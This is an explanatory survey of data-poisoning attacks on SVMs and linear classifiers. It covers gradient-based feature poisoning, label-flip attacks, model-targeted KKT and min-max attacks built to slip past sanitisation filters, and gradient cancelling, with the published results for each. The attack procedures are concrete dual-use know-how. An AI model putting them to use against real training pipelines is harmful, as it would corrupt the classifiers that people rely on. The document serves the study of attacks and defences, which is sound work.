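This treatment of kernels improved on earlier attacks on kernel methods, which, according to Biggio and colleagues, could construct their points only in the high-dimensional space into which a kernel implicitly maps the data. An attacker can't submit a point in that space, and there may be no email or image that maps to it. The 2012 attack moves the point in the original feature space, for example by changing an image's pixels, so the attacker can submit the result.

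### The algorithm

The complete procedure is short:

1. Train the machine on the clean data.
2. Copy any example of the attacked class and flip its label.
3. Add this point to the training data and update the solution.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation set and scale it to length 1.
5. Move the point by a small fixed distance t along the gradient.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the validation loss rises by less than a chosen threshold.

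The attacker can start from other points, as long as they lie deep enough inside the attacking class's margin, where a point with the attacking label clearly violates it. A starting point near the edge can drift out of the margin and become a reserve point. Its weight α_c is then zero, and because α_c multiplies the whole gradient, the attack stalls.

Gradient methods often search for the best step length at each iteration. Biggio and colleagues instead take many tiny steps, because it is hard to find how long a step can be while keeping all groups intact, and updating the solution after a large step can take a lot of computation. They leave calculating the largest safe step for later work.

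The small steps are computationally practical because the attacker does not retrain from scratch. Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method starts from the solution on the clean data and gradually raises the new point's weight from zero, adjusting the margin support vectors along the way. Whenever an example is about to change group, the method stops, updates the groups and the inverse matrix, and continues. After a finite number of these changes, it reaches the same solution as ordinary training. The groups can therefore change between steps of the attack, which treats them as fixed only when computing the gradient at the current position.

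With a linear kernel, the validation loss may keep rising as the point moves outwards, so the 2012 attack also stops when the point gets too far from the training data. The 2014 chapter instead sets a lower and an upper limit for every feature.

### Two clouds of points

Biggio and colleagues first ran the attack on artificial data with two features, where they could plot how the error varied with the poisoning point's position. Each class was a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.6 in each direction, centred at (−1.5, 0) for one class and (1.5, 0) for the other. They drew 25 training and 500 validation points per class and set C to 1. The attacker took a random point from the positive class, labelled it negative and moved it by gradient ascent. To check the result, the researchers also placed a poisoning point at positions across a square from −5 to 5 in both features and trained a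 new support vector machine for each position.

With the linear kernel, the attack point could move only within a smaller square, from −4 to 4, and the ascent ended in one of its corners. With the RBF kernel and γ = 0.5, the ascent stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss, where the classification error was also the highest in the whole square. The maps of hinge loss and classification error looked alike, which supports using the loss as a stand-in for the error.

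The one attack point, in a training set of 51, did modest damage. Over all its positions, the colour scales in Biggio and colleagues' plots run from about 1% to 6% classification error for the linear kernel and from 2% to 3.5% for the RBF kernel. Because the plots show the alternatives, it is well established here that the attack found good local maxima. The digits have 784 features, too many to plot this way, and Biggio and colleagues give no upper limit for them like the one Costa and colleagues later computed for logistic regression.

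### Handwritten digits

The main experiments used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear support vector machines with C = 1 to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each machine learned from 100 random images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. They measured the final error on MNIST's separate test images of the same two digits.

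In the runs shown, a single poisoning image, about 1% of the training set, raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack begins by flipping an image's label, so the starting error already includes the effect of one random label flip. The rise therefore measures the additional effect of using the gradient, which in these runs was far larger than the effect of the flip.

The attack visibly changed the images. The lower part of a 7 labelled 1 became straighter, like a 1. The lower part of a 9 labelled 8 became rounder, and a 4 labelled 0 gained a rounded smudge around its outline. Each image drifted towards the class named by its false label, unlike the point in the seven-point example, which moves deeper into the attacked class. The formula may explain this difference, because with a linear kernel the gradient pulls the poisoning image towards validation images of the attacked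 class that the machine misclassifies or nearly misclassifies. For the 7s, these are probably the ones that look most like 1s.

Validation error ended up higher than test error. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the validation set, which is plausible but incomplete. The attack chooses its point to do as much damage as possible on the 500 validation images, so some of that damage is specific to them, just as a model usually does better on its training data than on new data. The test error is therefore a more reliable measure of the attack's effect.

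In a further experiment, the researchers added several poisoning points to the same class, up to about 8% of the training data, and averaged the results over repeated random draws of training and validation images. Error rose steadily with the share of poisoned data but varied a great deal between runs. The 2014 chapter states that the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the 15–20% error that one point had caused in the single-point runs. In a set this small, that is roughly four to six images. The chapter attributes the difference to restarts. For the single-point results, the researchers ran the attack five times from different starting images and kept the best result, but they used no restarts in the averaged experiment.

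The famous figure is the best of five attempts. An attacker who knows the training data can restart as often as computing time allows, so the figure is a legitimate estimate of what such an attacker can do, but a poor estimate of what one optimised point typically does. The comparison with a random flip is also less even, because it sets the best of five attempts against that attempt's own starting point, which was not selected in this way.

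### How much the digit results support

A hundred training images is very few for this task, so each image has a large influence on the boundary, as does the poisoning point. Biggio and colleagues also attribute the high variance to the small training set. If an attacker needed to poison 5% of the training data whatever its size, that would mean five images in a set of 100 and 5,000 in a set of 100,000, but the 2012 experiments do not test whether the required share stays the same. The results show that a support vector machine can be fragile when data are scarce, but give little idea of what one point could do to a machine trained on all of MNIST.

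The attacker also knows every training example. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker without this knowledge could collect similar data, such as network traffic in the case of intrusion detection, and use it to build the poison. They tested this approach only for evasion, using real PDF files, with 500 training files in each run and keyword counts as features. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them could break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get malware past a linear support vector machine. The success rate was only slightly lower when the attacker worked from a substitute model trained on 100 other files. The poisoning experiments used only handwritten digits and assumed full knowledge, so the chapter offers much less evidence for poisoning than for evasion.

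Biggio and colleagues worry most about the assumption that the attacker controls the label. To get a 7 labelled as a 1, the attacker would need an inattentive labeller or access to the labels. By the end of the attack the image looks somewhat more like a 1, which might help, but the researchers did not ask anyone to check the labels. They also point out that digits are an unusually convenient case, because the features are the image itself. To poison a spam filter, the attacker would have to write an email whose features, after the filter's processing, match the optimised point, and such an email may not exist.

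Other simplifications make the attack weaker than it could be. The multi-point attack picks its starting images at random and optimises one point at a time, although moving all the points together might do more damage. Biggio and colleagues describe the procedure as crude, and an attacker with the same knowledge and budget could cause at least as many errors as it did.

The comparison with random flips may overstate the benefit of using the gradient. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) compares a bilevel gradient attack of this kind with a simpler method that does not solve the bilevel problem. It tests both on linear support vector machines with C = 1 and C = 100, using two of the same digit pairs, 4 against 0 and 9 against 8, and adding 100 poisoning images, or 20% of the training set. The simpler method did comparable damage in much less time. Random flips are evidently a weak baseline, and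 at large budgets well-chosen mislabelled points may be effective without an exact gradient.

### What limits the influence of one point

The gradient is proportional to the poisoning point's weight α_c, which can't exceed C, so each step of the attack moves the boundary less when C is small. Demontis and colleagues tested this with full knowledge of the target, using 500 training images of 8s and 9s and up to 125 poisoning points, or 20% of the combined set. Over ten random splits, the attack damaged SVMs with C = 100 significantly more than those with C = 0.01. Barely altered digits did great damage to the SVMs with the large C, while the digits built for the small C had large, visible changes.

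But C also caps the weights of the clean examples, which hold the boundary in place. In the seven-point example, lowering C from 1 to 0.5 makes the attack easier. The weights of the positive examples reach the cap sooner, so the machine misclassifies those examples once x_c passes 4 instead of 4.5. A small C protects the machine much better when many clean examples counteract a bad one than when only a few do.

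The kernel and the range of the features also limit the attack. An RBF kernel never exceeds 1, whereas the linear kernel of two images with pixels between 0 and 1 could in principle reach 784, although real digits are mostly black and stay well below that. Consistent with this, the poisoning point in the Gaussian experiment did less damage at its worst position with the RBF kernel than with the linear one. Demontis and colleagues also found that non-linear models were generally more robust than linear ones.

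The 2014 chapter contains a mathematical limit too, in a section about privacy. There, Biggio and colleagues ask how much a trained machine can reveal about one training example, which depends on how far the machine changes when that example does. Suppose that the kernel corresponds to F features, that no example is longer than κ in that feature space, and that training treats b as one more weight. Then replacing one example changes the weights by at most

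4Cκ√F,

where the change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. The limit holds for any replacement, so it covers the best poisoning point as well as a careless mistake. For an RBF kernel κ is 1, but the number of features is infinite, and the chapter has to approximate the kernel with a finite number of them.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful on the digit task. With C = 1, 784 pixels and one constant feature for b, κ can be as large as √785, and the limit comes to 3,140, an average of 4 for every weight. Changing the weight of a single white pixel by 4 is enough to move an example from one margin past the other. The limit tightens if C shrinks as the training set grows. According to the chapter, C typically falls in proportion to 1/n for n examples, so each example matters less as n increases.

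Biggio and colleagues also suggest replacing the hinge loss. The hinge loss grows without bound as an example moves further onto the wrong side, so even an extreme outlier continues to influence the boundary. A *ramp loss* rises in the same way at first and then stays constant, and beyond that point a small move of the boundary no longer changes the outlier's loss. However, training is no longer convex, so it takes more computation and there may be several local minima.

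## Attacks that only change labels

An attacker who cannot write training examples may still be able to label them. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' reports, where anyone with an account can mark mail wrongly. In a *label-flip attack*, the attacker reverses the labels of at most L of the n training examples, so the poisoning budget is L/n. The attack by Biggio and colleagues instead fixes a poisoning point's label and changes its features.

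### Why the flips are hard to choose

An attacker who can only flip binary labels has no gradient to follow and must compare whole sets of flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

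Testing each flip on its own would take only n training runs, but it would miss damage that flips cause only in combination. Take the six clean examples from the previous section, three at x = +1 labelled + and three at x = −1 labelled −, with C = 1. Flipping any one label does not move the boundary, because the other two examples at the same point outweigh it. If the attacker flips two of the labels at x = +1, the trained machine has w = 0 and b = −1 and classifies every input as negative.

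Because the exact problem is NP-hard, both papers settle for good sets of flips.

### Guided random search

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov presented the oldest of the methods for support vector machines in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), which they call a preliminary investigation. As Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe it, the attacker draws many candidate sets of label flips, trains a support vector machine on each and keeps the set with the highest test error. The attacker favours reserve points in the draws, because a reserve point with a flipped label violates the margin badly and pulls the boundary towards itself.

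The 2015 paper revises this attack and gives each example a score,

vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1 sᵢ − 0.1 qᵢ,

and the attacker flips the L examples with the lowest scores. Here αᵢ is the example's weight in the clean machine, and sᵢ measures how far it lies on the correct side of the clean boundary. The last term, qᵢ, does the same for a boundary drawn at random. It makes the flips work together, because examples that all contradict the same random boundary tend to turn the real one in the same direction. The attacker repeats this with new random boundaries and keeps the flips that turn the real boundary through the largest angle. The printed objective maximises the cosine of that angle, which would select the smallest turn, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

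### Turning two opposed problems into one

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert start from the bilevel problem, in which the attacker and the learner want opposite things, and replace it with an easier one. Let S be the clean training set, S′ the same set after the flips, and g(S′, f) the regularised loss of a machine f on S′. Their attack, ALFA, looks for the flips that minimise

g(S′, f_S′) − g(S′, f_S),

where f_S is the machine trained on clean data and f_S′ the one trained on flipped data. The attacker wants labels that the clean machine gets badly wrong but a new machine can fit well. The learner also wants to fit the labels it receives, so the two no longer pull in opposite directions. The price is that the error on clean data has dropped out of the objective. ALFA relies on the assumption that a machine which fits the wrong labels will do badly on the right ones.

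The search includes every example twice, once with each label, and divides a total weight of 1 between the two copies. It then alternates between training a support vector machine on the weighted copies and choosing new weights with that machine held fixed. When all flips count equally toward the attacker's limit, choosing the weights amounts to ranking the examples by how much a flip would lower the objective. The objective falls with each round, though it may settle at a local minimum. The search usually converged in 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds for 300 examples.

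The algorithm starts with the new machine's losses set to zero, so in the first round the ranking selects the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary. Later rounds revise that choice. The *furthest-first* attack simply flips the examples furthest from the boundary. It is an important baseline because ALFA's extra rounds are justified only if ALFA outperforms it.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared these methods on ten public datasets, with equal numbers of examples from both classes. They averaged 60 repetitions and recorded the percentage of labels that the attacker had to flip before test error reached 50%, the level of random guessing. With 200 training examples, five of the datasets gave these results:

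| Dataset | Linear, random | Linear, furthest-first | Linear, ALFA | RBF, random | RBF, furthest-first | RBF, ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |

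With the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert claim the same for the linear kernel, but in their results furthest-first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and tied on another, and random flips beat both on dna. Most of the benefit against a linear SVM therefore comes from flipping distant examples, which takes one training run and a sort.

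The very low figures for covtype should be read with some caution, because the RBF machine's error never goes below 35% in the plots for that dataset. It was already closer to guessing than to useful classification.

As the training set in this experiment grew from 100 to 300 examples, the required share of poisoned labels stayed roughly level or fell for the linear kernel, but usually rose for the RBF kernel. On the acoustic dataset, for instance, ALFA's required share went from 17.1% to 17.4% with the linear kernel and from 2.9% to 7.8% with the RBF kernel. Three hundred examples is a very small training set, so these trends may not continue in larger ones.

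### A gradient for labels

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also let the training labels take any value in an interval, which gives them a gradient. Write y for the original labels, z for the altered ones and f_z for the machine trained on z. The attacker maximises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f_z(xᵢ)),

which measures the losses against the original labels. As in the feature attack, the attacker assumes that no example changes group. If the label z_ℓ of one example increases at a rate of 1, every other margin support vector i must satisfy

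Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ α′ⱼ + zᵢ b′ + zᵢ K(xᵢ, x_ℓ) α_ℓ = 0,

where Q now contains the altered labels and j runs over the margin support vectors. If example ℓ is itself a margin support vector, its own equation has f_z(x_ℓ) as an additional term on the left. The balance between the classes also changes, because the moving label appears in it:

Σⱼ zⱼ α′ⱼ + α_ℓ = 0.

Solving this linear system gives the response of the machine, and from it the gradient for every label.

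For a reserve point, α_ℓ is zero, and so is the gradient. The gradient therefore gives no information about the examples that the other attacks tend to flip. The labels of these examples start to move only after changes to other labels have turned the examples into support vectors. The attacker must also convert the fractional labels back into valid class labels. At regular intervals, the algorithm flips the labels that have moved furthest from their original values, allowing one more flip each time, and continues from there until it has made L flips.

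Another attack in the paper, *correlated clusters*, uses no gradient. It starts from several single label flips chosen at random, tries changing one label at a time, retrains to measure the error and keeps the most damaging sets of flips.

The researchers tested all these attacks on two artificial datasets with two features. A straight line separates the classes in one dataset, and a parabola separates them in the other. They trained on 200 examples, tested on 800, and flipped 20 of the training labels (10%). The chosen flips generally did more damage than random ones, even though the random attack kept the best of ten draws. On the parabolic data, the correlated clusters attack raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 2.5% to 21.75%. The gradient method did better than ALFA on the data with a straight boundary but not on the parabolic data. None of the searches gives an upper limit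 on the damage.

### Random flips at a larger scale

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, provide a recent baseline for random flips. They trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from MNIST and 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and tested on 2,000 images from each. Both datasets have ten classes, and they gave each flipped image a random wrong label.

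Flipping 20% of the labels lowered a linear support vector machine's accuracy from 84.0% to 79.1% on MNIST and from 76.7% to 70.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point on either dataset. Small differences may be due to chance, because the experiment used a single random seed and the support vector machine did slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%.

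This measures the effect of random noise, and a learner that tolerates random noise may not tolerate an optimised attack. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested a support vector machine that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had modified to resist label noise, and found that it withstood random label flips but still degraded badly under ALFA.

### Changing one chosen prediction

The attacks described so far raise the overall error. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who wants a particular prediction for one test input, such as a loan applicant who wants approval. This attacker can change only training labels and knows that the victim will train a linear classifier, but not with which loss or training procedure. Gupta and colleagues define the *robustness* of a dataset for a given target as the smallest number of label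 flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the desired class.

They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. The proof translates a known hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. A vertex cover is a set of nodes in a network that includes at least one end of every link. Each node becomes a negative training example, and each link becomes a positive one. A link's example has the features of its two ends plus one extra feature. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. The construction is meant to force the attacker to flip, for every link, the label of the link or of one of its ends, so that the smallest set of flips corresponds to the smallest cover.

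The published proof sketch does not account for the offset b. A classifier with b = −1 and every weight at 0.5 fits all the labels and the target without any flips, for any network. Adding enough all-zero examples labelled + easily repairs the proof by keeping b from being negative, so the theorem still holds.

Computing the exact number is infeasible for large datasets, so Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, find the smallest number of flips for each part exactly and add up the results. Any set of flips that works for the whole dataset also works within each part, so the sum cannot exceed the true number. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong. Flipping those examples' labels is enough for the attack, because this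 classifier then fits all the data and the target's desired label.

The upper bounds can be small. On a task of telling handwritten 4s from 0s, the average was about 11 flips among 1,404 training examples, and for one image it was two. But the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and the victim's training may find a different one. When the researchers flipped the labels and retrained, targets in the digit task got the desired class only 17% of the time. Across the five datasets with average upper bounds of about 4% of the labels or less, the success rate was between 17% and 55%. It reached 93% or more on eight datasets, where the attacker had to flip between 13% and 32% of the labels on average.

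The lower bounds average less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, so they offer little reassurance. They are probably this low because a linear classifier with hundreds of weights can fit almost any labelling of a small part of the data. Even a high lower bound would not guarantee that a particular learner is safe, because the definition counts every flip needed to make the data perfectly separable, whereas real training tolerates errors. On a dataset of tweets represented by word counts, a rival method that is given the victim's model used an average of 216 flips and succeeded 54% of the time. The upper bound on the same dataset averaged 4,256 flips, with a success rate of almost 100%.

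### Labels compared with features

An attacker who controls only labels has to find influential examples in the data instead of creating them by choosing their features. In the six-point example, adding one point at x = 5 ruins the machine, but an attacker limited to flips needs to change two of the six labels because no clean example lies that far out. An advantage of a flip over an added point is that it removes a correct example as well as inserting a wrong one.

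An RBF kernel limits what a feature attacker can gain by moving a point far away, but this does not help against a label attacker, who never moves points. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggest that non-linear SVMs may be less secure against label flips than linear ones, because a curved boundary bends easily around a few wrong labels. This fits the results for ALFA, which needed a smaller share of flips with the RBF kernel than with the linear one on every dataset of 200 examples.

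Flips are also easier to carry out, because the attacker does not have to construct an email or image with particular features. However, they are harder to hide from a person who checks the labels, because the damaging flips tend to be on examples far from the boundary, which are usually the clearest members of their class. A checker is more likely to accept a wrong label on an ambiguous example, but flipping the examples nearest the boundary did much less harm in experiments by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert. With 200 training examples, an attacker who flipped those nearest the boundary had to change between 37% and 84% of all the labels before the error reached 50%.

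## Choosing the desired model first and then the data

In a *model-targeted attack*, the attacker first picks the *target parameters*, the values at which training should end, and then looks for data that produces them. A gradient attack changes the data without choosing the final parameters in advance.

The same problem arises outside security. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes machine teaching as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Zhu hopes it will improve education. A teacher knows what the student should conclude and chooses the examples accordingly. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put an attacker in the teacher's place.

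### The gradients have to cancel

The stationarity condition requires the gradients from the clean data, the penalty and the poison to sum to zero at the target parameters. Because the attacker has already fixed those parameters, the first two gradients are known and only the poison is unknown. The attacker doesn't need to work out how the trained model would respond to a small change in the data, so the attack doesn't require inverting a Hessian or retraining the model at every step.

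In the ridge regression example with one weight, the clean data and the penalty contribute 6w − 5 to the gradient, and a poisoning point at x with the label −2 adds x(wx + 2). To make training end at w = 0, the attacker needs 2x = 5, so x = 2.5. For w = −0.5, the poison has to contribute 8, but a single point with this label contributes at most 2, when x = 2. The attacker therefore needs four points, and four copies at x = 2 bring the trained weight to exactly −0.5. If the attacker could also choose the label, one point at x = 1 with the label −8.5 would be enough.

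For a linear classifier trained on n clean examples with a ridge penalty, write w_T for the target parameters and ℓ for the loss on one example. The condition is

λw_T + (1/n) Σ_clean ∇ℓ(w_T; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1/n) Σ_poison ∇ℓ(w_T; x_c, y_c) = 0.

With the hinge loss, a point that violates the margin has the gradient −y_c x_c and a point beyond the margin has none. If g is the average gradient of the clean data at w_T, the poisoning points must violate the margin of the target model and satisfy

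Σ_poison y_c x_c = n(g + λw_T).

This training problem is convex and has only one solution, so training on any data that meets the condition leads to the target. A neural network's training loss can have many flat points, so for neural networks the condition is necessary but does not guarantee that training will end at the target.

### Small changes to existing data

Mei and Zhu fixed the target weights but did not take this shortcut. Their attacker can alter the features of every training example, and does so to minimise the squared distance between the trained and target weights plus a penalty on the size of the alterations. They find the alterations by gradient descent, using the implicit differentiation described earlier.

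The goal of one test was to make a support vector machine judge 1,600 wines by alcohol content alone. The target weights came from a second machine trained on labels that depended only on alcohol. The attack reached these weights with alterations totaling 370 on a squared scale. A simple method that moved each wine just far enough to have no hinge loss under the target needed 515. In another test, the attack made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". Both attacks could alter any example in the dataset, so the tests show how small the alterations can be but not how few examples an attacker needs to alter.

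The penalty on changes to the data strongly affects the result. Mei and Zhu also attacked a regression line fitted to the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The line falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If the penalty is the sum of squared changes, the best attack alters the values for almost every year, by at most five days each. If it is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only one year, at one end of the record. The same formulas give a change of about 170 days for that year, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

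### Turning a filter into a constraint

A defender can remove suspicious points before training, which is called *sanitisation*. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past such filters. Their defender scores how unusual each training point looks, deletes the most unusual 5% of each class and trains a linear support vector machine on the rest. They considered five filters:

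| Filter | Points it removes | How the attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | far from the average of their class | stays within a set distance of the average |
| Slab | far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | stays within a band |
| Loss | badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | has a low loss at the target parameters |
| SVD | far outside the main directions in which the data vary | clusters the poison |
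| Nearest neighbours | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | clusters the poison |

An attacker can treat a defence such as the L2 filter as a constraint, just like the limits on pixel values. If the filter deletes every point more than ten units from its class average, the attacker keeps the poisoned points within ten units. The defender computes the averages from clean and poisoned data together, but a small amount of poison hardly moves them, so Koh and colleagues fitted the filter to the clean data alone. When they refitted it as the poison changed, one of their attacks improved by only a few percentage points.

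The loss filter is harder to plan for because the points it removes depend on the trained model, which depends on the poison. Choosing target parameters first solves this problem because, if the attack works, the trained model will be close to the target. The attacker then only has to choose points that the target model fits well.

Clustering is effective against the remaining two filters because a point surrounded by copies of itself is not isolated, and a large enough cluster becomes one of the main directions of the data. It also barely restricts the attacker. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, if the safe region of each class is convex, poison at two locations, one per class, can produce any parameters that a set of poisoning points can produce, with no more total weight. This holds for the hinge loss because two points of the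 same class that violate the margin have the same combined gradient as two copies of their midpoint, which is also safe and violates the margin. However, the theorem allows fractional copies, so, as Costa and colleagues point out, it doesn't settle the case of a fixed whole number of points in each class.

### Three attacks and their results

Koh and colleagues compared three attacks. The *influence attack* uses the gradient ascent described in earlier sections, without target parameters, and restricts the poison to two locations within the safe region. The *KKT attack*, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, fixes target parameters and finds the two poison locations that bring the total gradient at those parameters as close to zero as possible. This problem is convex for a hinge loss and a given split of the poison between the classes.

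The *min-max attack* replaces the test loss with the loss on the whole training set, including the poison. The attacker maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises, which makes the problem much easier to solve than a bilevel one. The attacker repeatedly adds the safe point with the highest loss under the current model and updates the model. On its own, this procedure picks points that no model fits well, so Koh and colleagues also require each point to have a low loss at the target parameters. Without that requirement, the loss filter kept the error on the Enron spam dataset at 10.0%.

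The budget was 3% of the clean training set, which is about 124 emails for Enron. The defender therefore deleted more points than the attacker added. The researchers ran the filters one at a time, and the errors below are those under the filter that worked best against the attack:

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Error before | Attack | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | influence | 18.3% |
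| Enron, spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | KKT | 22.5% |
| Enron, spam | 4,137 | 2.9% | min-max | 23.7% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | best attack | 29% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 7.5% | min-max | 13.7% |
| Dogfish, photographs | 1,800 | 1.3% | influence | 8% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | influence | hardly changed |

For the ten digits, the figure covers only the L2 and loss filters. The two text datasets were the most vulnerable. Koh and colleagues suspect this is because those datasets have more features and are harder to separate with a flat boundary, but they leave the question open.

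Choosing a target model first also made the attack much faster. The KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, compared with 286 minutes for the influence attack, even though the influence attack used a graphics processor.

Coordinating the poisoned points also mattered. When the researchers let the influence attack spread its points out, the loss and SVD filters held the error to 11%. They also tried a version of the label-flip attack ALFA, which could only add examples with flipped labels. It raised the error by two percentage points against the L2 filter alone. The earlier label-flip experiments had no filter, so they are a poor guide to what flips can do against a defender who removes outliers.

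These attackers knew the test examples in advance. When they had only the clean training data, the error on Enron fell to 10.9% for the influence attack, 16.5% for KKT and 19.0% for min-max. They also assumed the defender would train the support vector machine to its exact solution. When the defender instead made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent or used logistic loss, the attacks still got past four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. Koh and colleagues therefore advise attackers to leave a wider safety margin against that filter.

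### Adding points until the model arrives

The KKT attack needs to know the number of poisoning points in advance and does not guarantee that the model will reach the target. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, instead add one point at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the point whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target model by the most.
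3. Add that point and repeat.

Each new point makes the current model more costly relative to the target, so training shifts towards the target. The largest loss difference in step 2 also measures how far the two models are apart. For a convex loss with suitable regularisation, Suya and colleagues prove that after T points this difference is at most

(α(T) + L(w_T) − L(w_clean)) / (γT),

where L is the total loss on the clean data, w_clean is the model trained on clean data, γ is a constant for the given target and task, and α(T) grows only like log T. The distance therefore falls to zero as the attacker adds points, provided that some training data can produce the target at all. A target with a low loss on the clean data is easier to reach.

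The same comparison of losses gives a minimum number of points. Take any other model that fits the clean data better than the target does. The poison has to make up the difference, and no single point can contribute more than the largest loss difference between the two models. Ignoring regularisation, the number of points is at least

(L(w_T) − L(w)) / max over (x, y) of [ℓ(w; x, y) − ℓ(w_T; x, y)]

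for every alternative model w. In the ridge example with the target −0.5, where the fixed penalty counts as part of L, the target's objective is 3.25 higher than that of w = 0. A point labelled −2 can make up at most 2, so the attacker needs at least two points. Comparing the target with models closer to it raises the bound to four, which is the true number.

In experiments with linear support vector machines, the lower bound was sometimes close to the number of points the attack used. On Adult, a dataset of census records, Suya and colleagues chose a cluster of people whom the clean model correctly classified as having low incomes, and a target model that classified them all as having high incomes. Their attack added 1,866 points to 15,682 clean ones and lowered accuracy on the cluster from 100% to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the resulting model with fewer than about 1,667 points.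 With the same number of points as their attack, the KKT attack left accuracy at 15.4%.

The gap was wider for the digits 1 and 7, where lowering accuracy from 98.9% to 94.6% took 1,737 points, or 13% of the clean training set, compared with a bound of 874. Even the bound is well above 3% of the clean data, which is consistent with the failure of the influence attack on the same digits. KKT and the attack by Suya and colleagues did about equally well against support vector machines here, but KKT did much worse against logistic regression because its optimisation problem is no longer convex. With 3,907 points and a target error of 15%, KKT left accuracy at 97.1%, compared with 87.1% for the other attack. None of these experiments included a sanitisation filter.

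### Targets that are out of reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a threshold that the attacker can compute without training a model. For logistic regression without a penalty, a point with t = y_c w_T·x_c has the gradient −y_c x_c/(1 + eᵗ). Multiplying this by w_T gives −t/(1 + eᵗ), which can be arbitrarily large for points on the wrong side of the boundary but never falls below about −0.278. Points on the correct side support the target model, but their gradients shrink as they get further from the boundary.

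Multiplying the whole cancellation condition by w_T then shows that the poison, as a share of the clean data, must be at least

τ = w_T·g / 0.278,

where g is again the average clean gradient. If w_T·g is negative, any amount of poison is enough. The product is positive when lengthening the target weights would raise the loss on the clean data, as is typical for a model that gets most of them wrong. If the attacker can choose any features, the threshold is also sufficient. Least-squares regression has no such threshold when the attacker chooses both features and labels, because one point can then have any gradient at all.

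The threshold applies to particular parameters, though, and many parameters give the same predictions. Suppose the clean examples lie at x = 1 with the label + and at x = −1 with the label −, and the classifier has a single weight and no offset. Every negative weight misclassifies all of them, but the cost differs enormously:

| Target weight | Poison needed, as a share of the clean data | Position of the poison labelled − |
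|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 19% | 13 |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | 128 |

An attacker who chooses a shorter target can do the same damage with far less poison, as long as the system accepts extreme inputs. If it accepts only values between −1 and 1, every negative target requires more poisoned examples than clean ones. A high threshold for one harmful model is therefore weak evidence that the learner is safe, unless the features are bounded and the attacker has chosen the target well.

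### Gradient cancelling on neural networks

Lu and colleagues build the poison with *gradient cancelling*. They start with copies of random training images, keep the labels and adjust the pixels of all the copies together to shrink the total gradient at the target parameters. The method refines the KKT attack and works with any differentiable loss. A related method, gradient matching, only aligns the direction of the poison's gradient with a harmful one.

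They found target models by directly changing the parameters of trained models, within a size limit, to lower accuracy as much as possible. An attacker who can only supply data cannot change the parameters directly, but can use the altered model as a target when designing the poison. They then retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images. The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points and the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. TGDA is an earlier poisoning attack.

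| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Drop at the target | τ | Cancelling, 3% | Cancelling, 100% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
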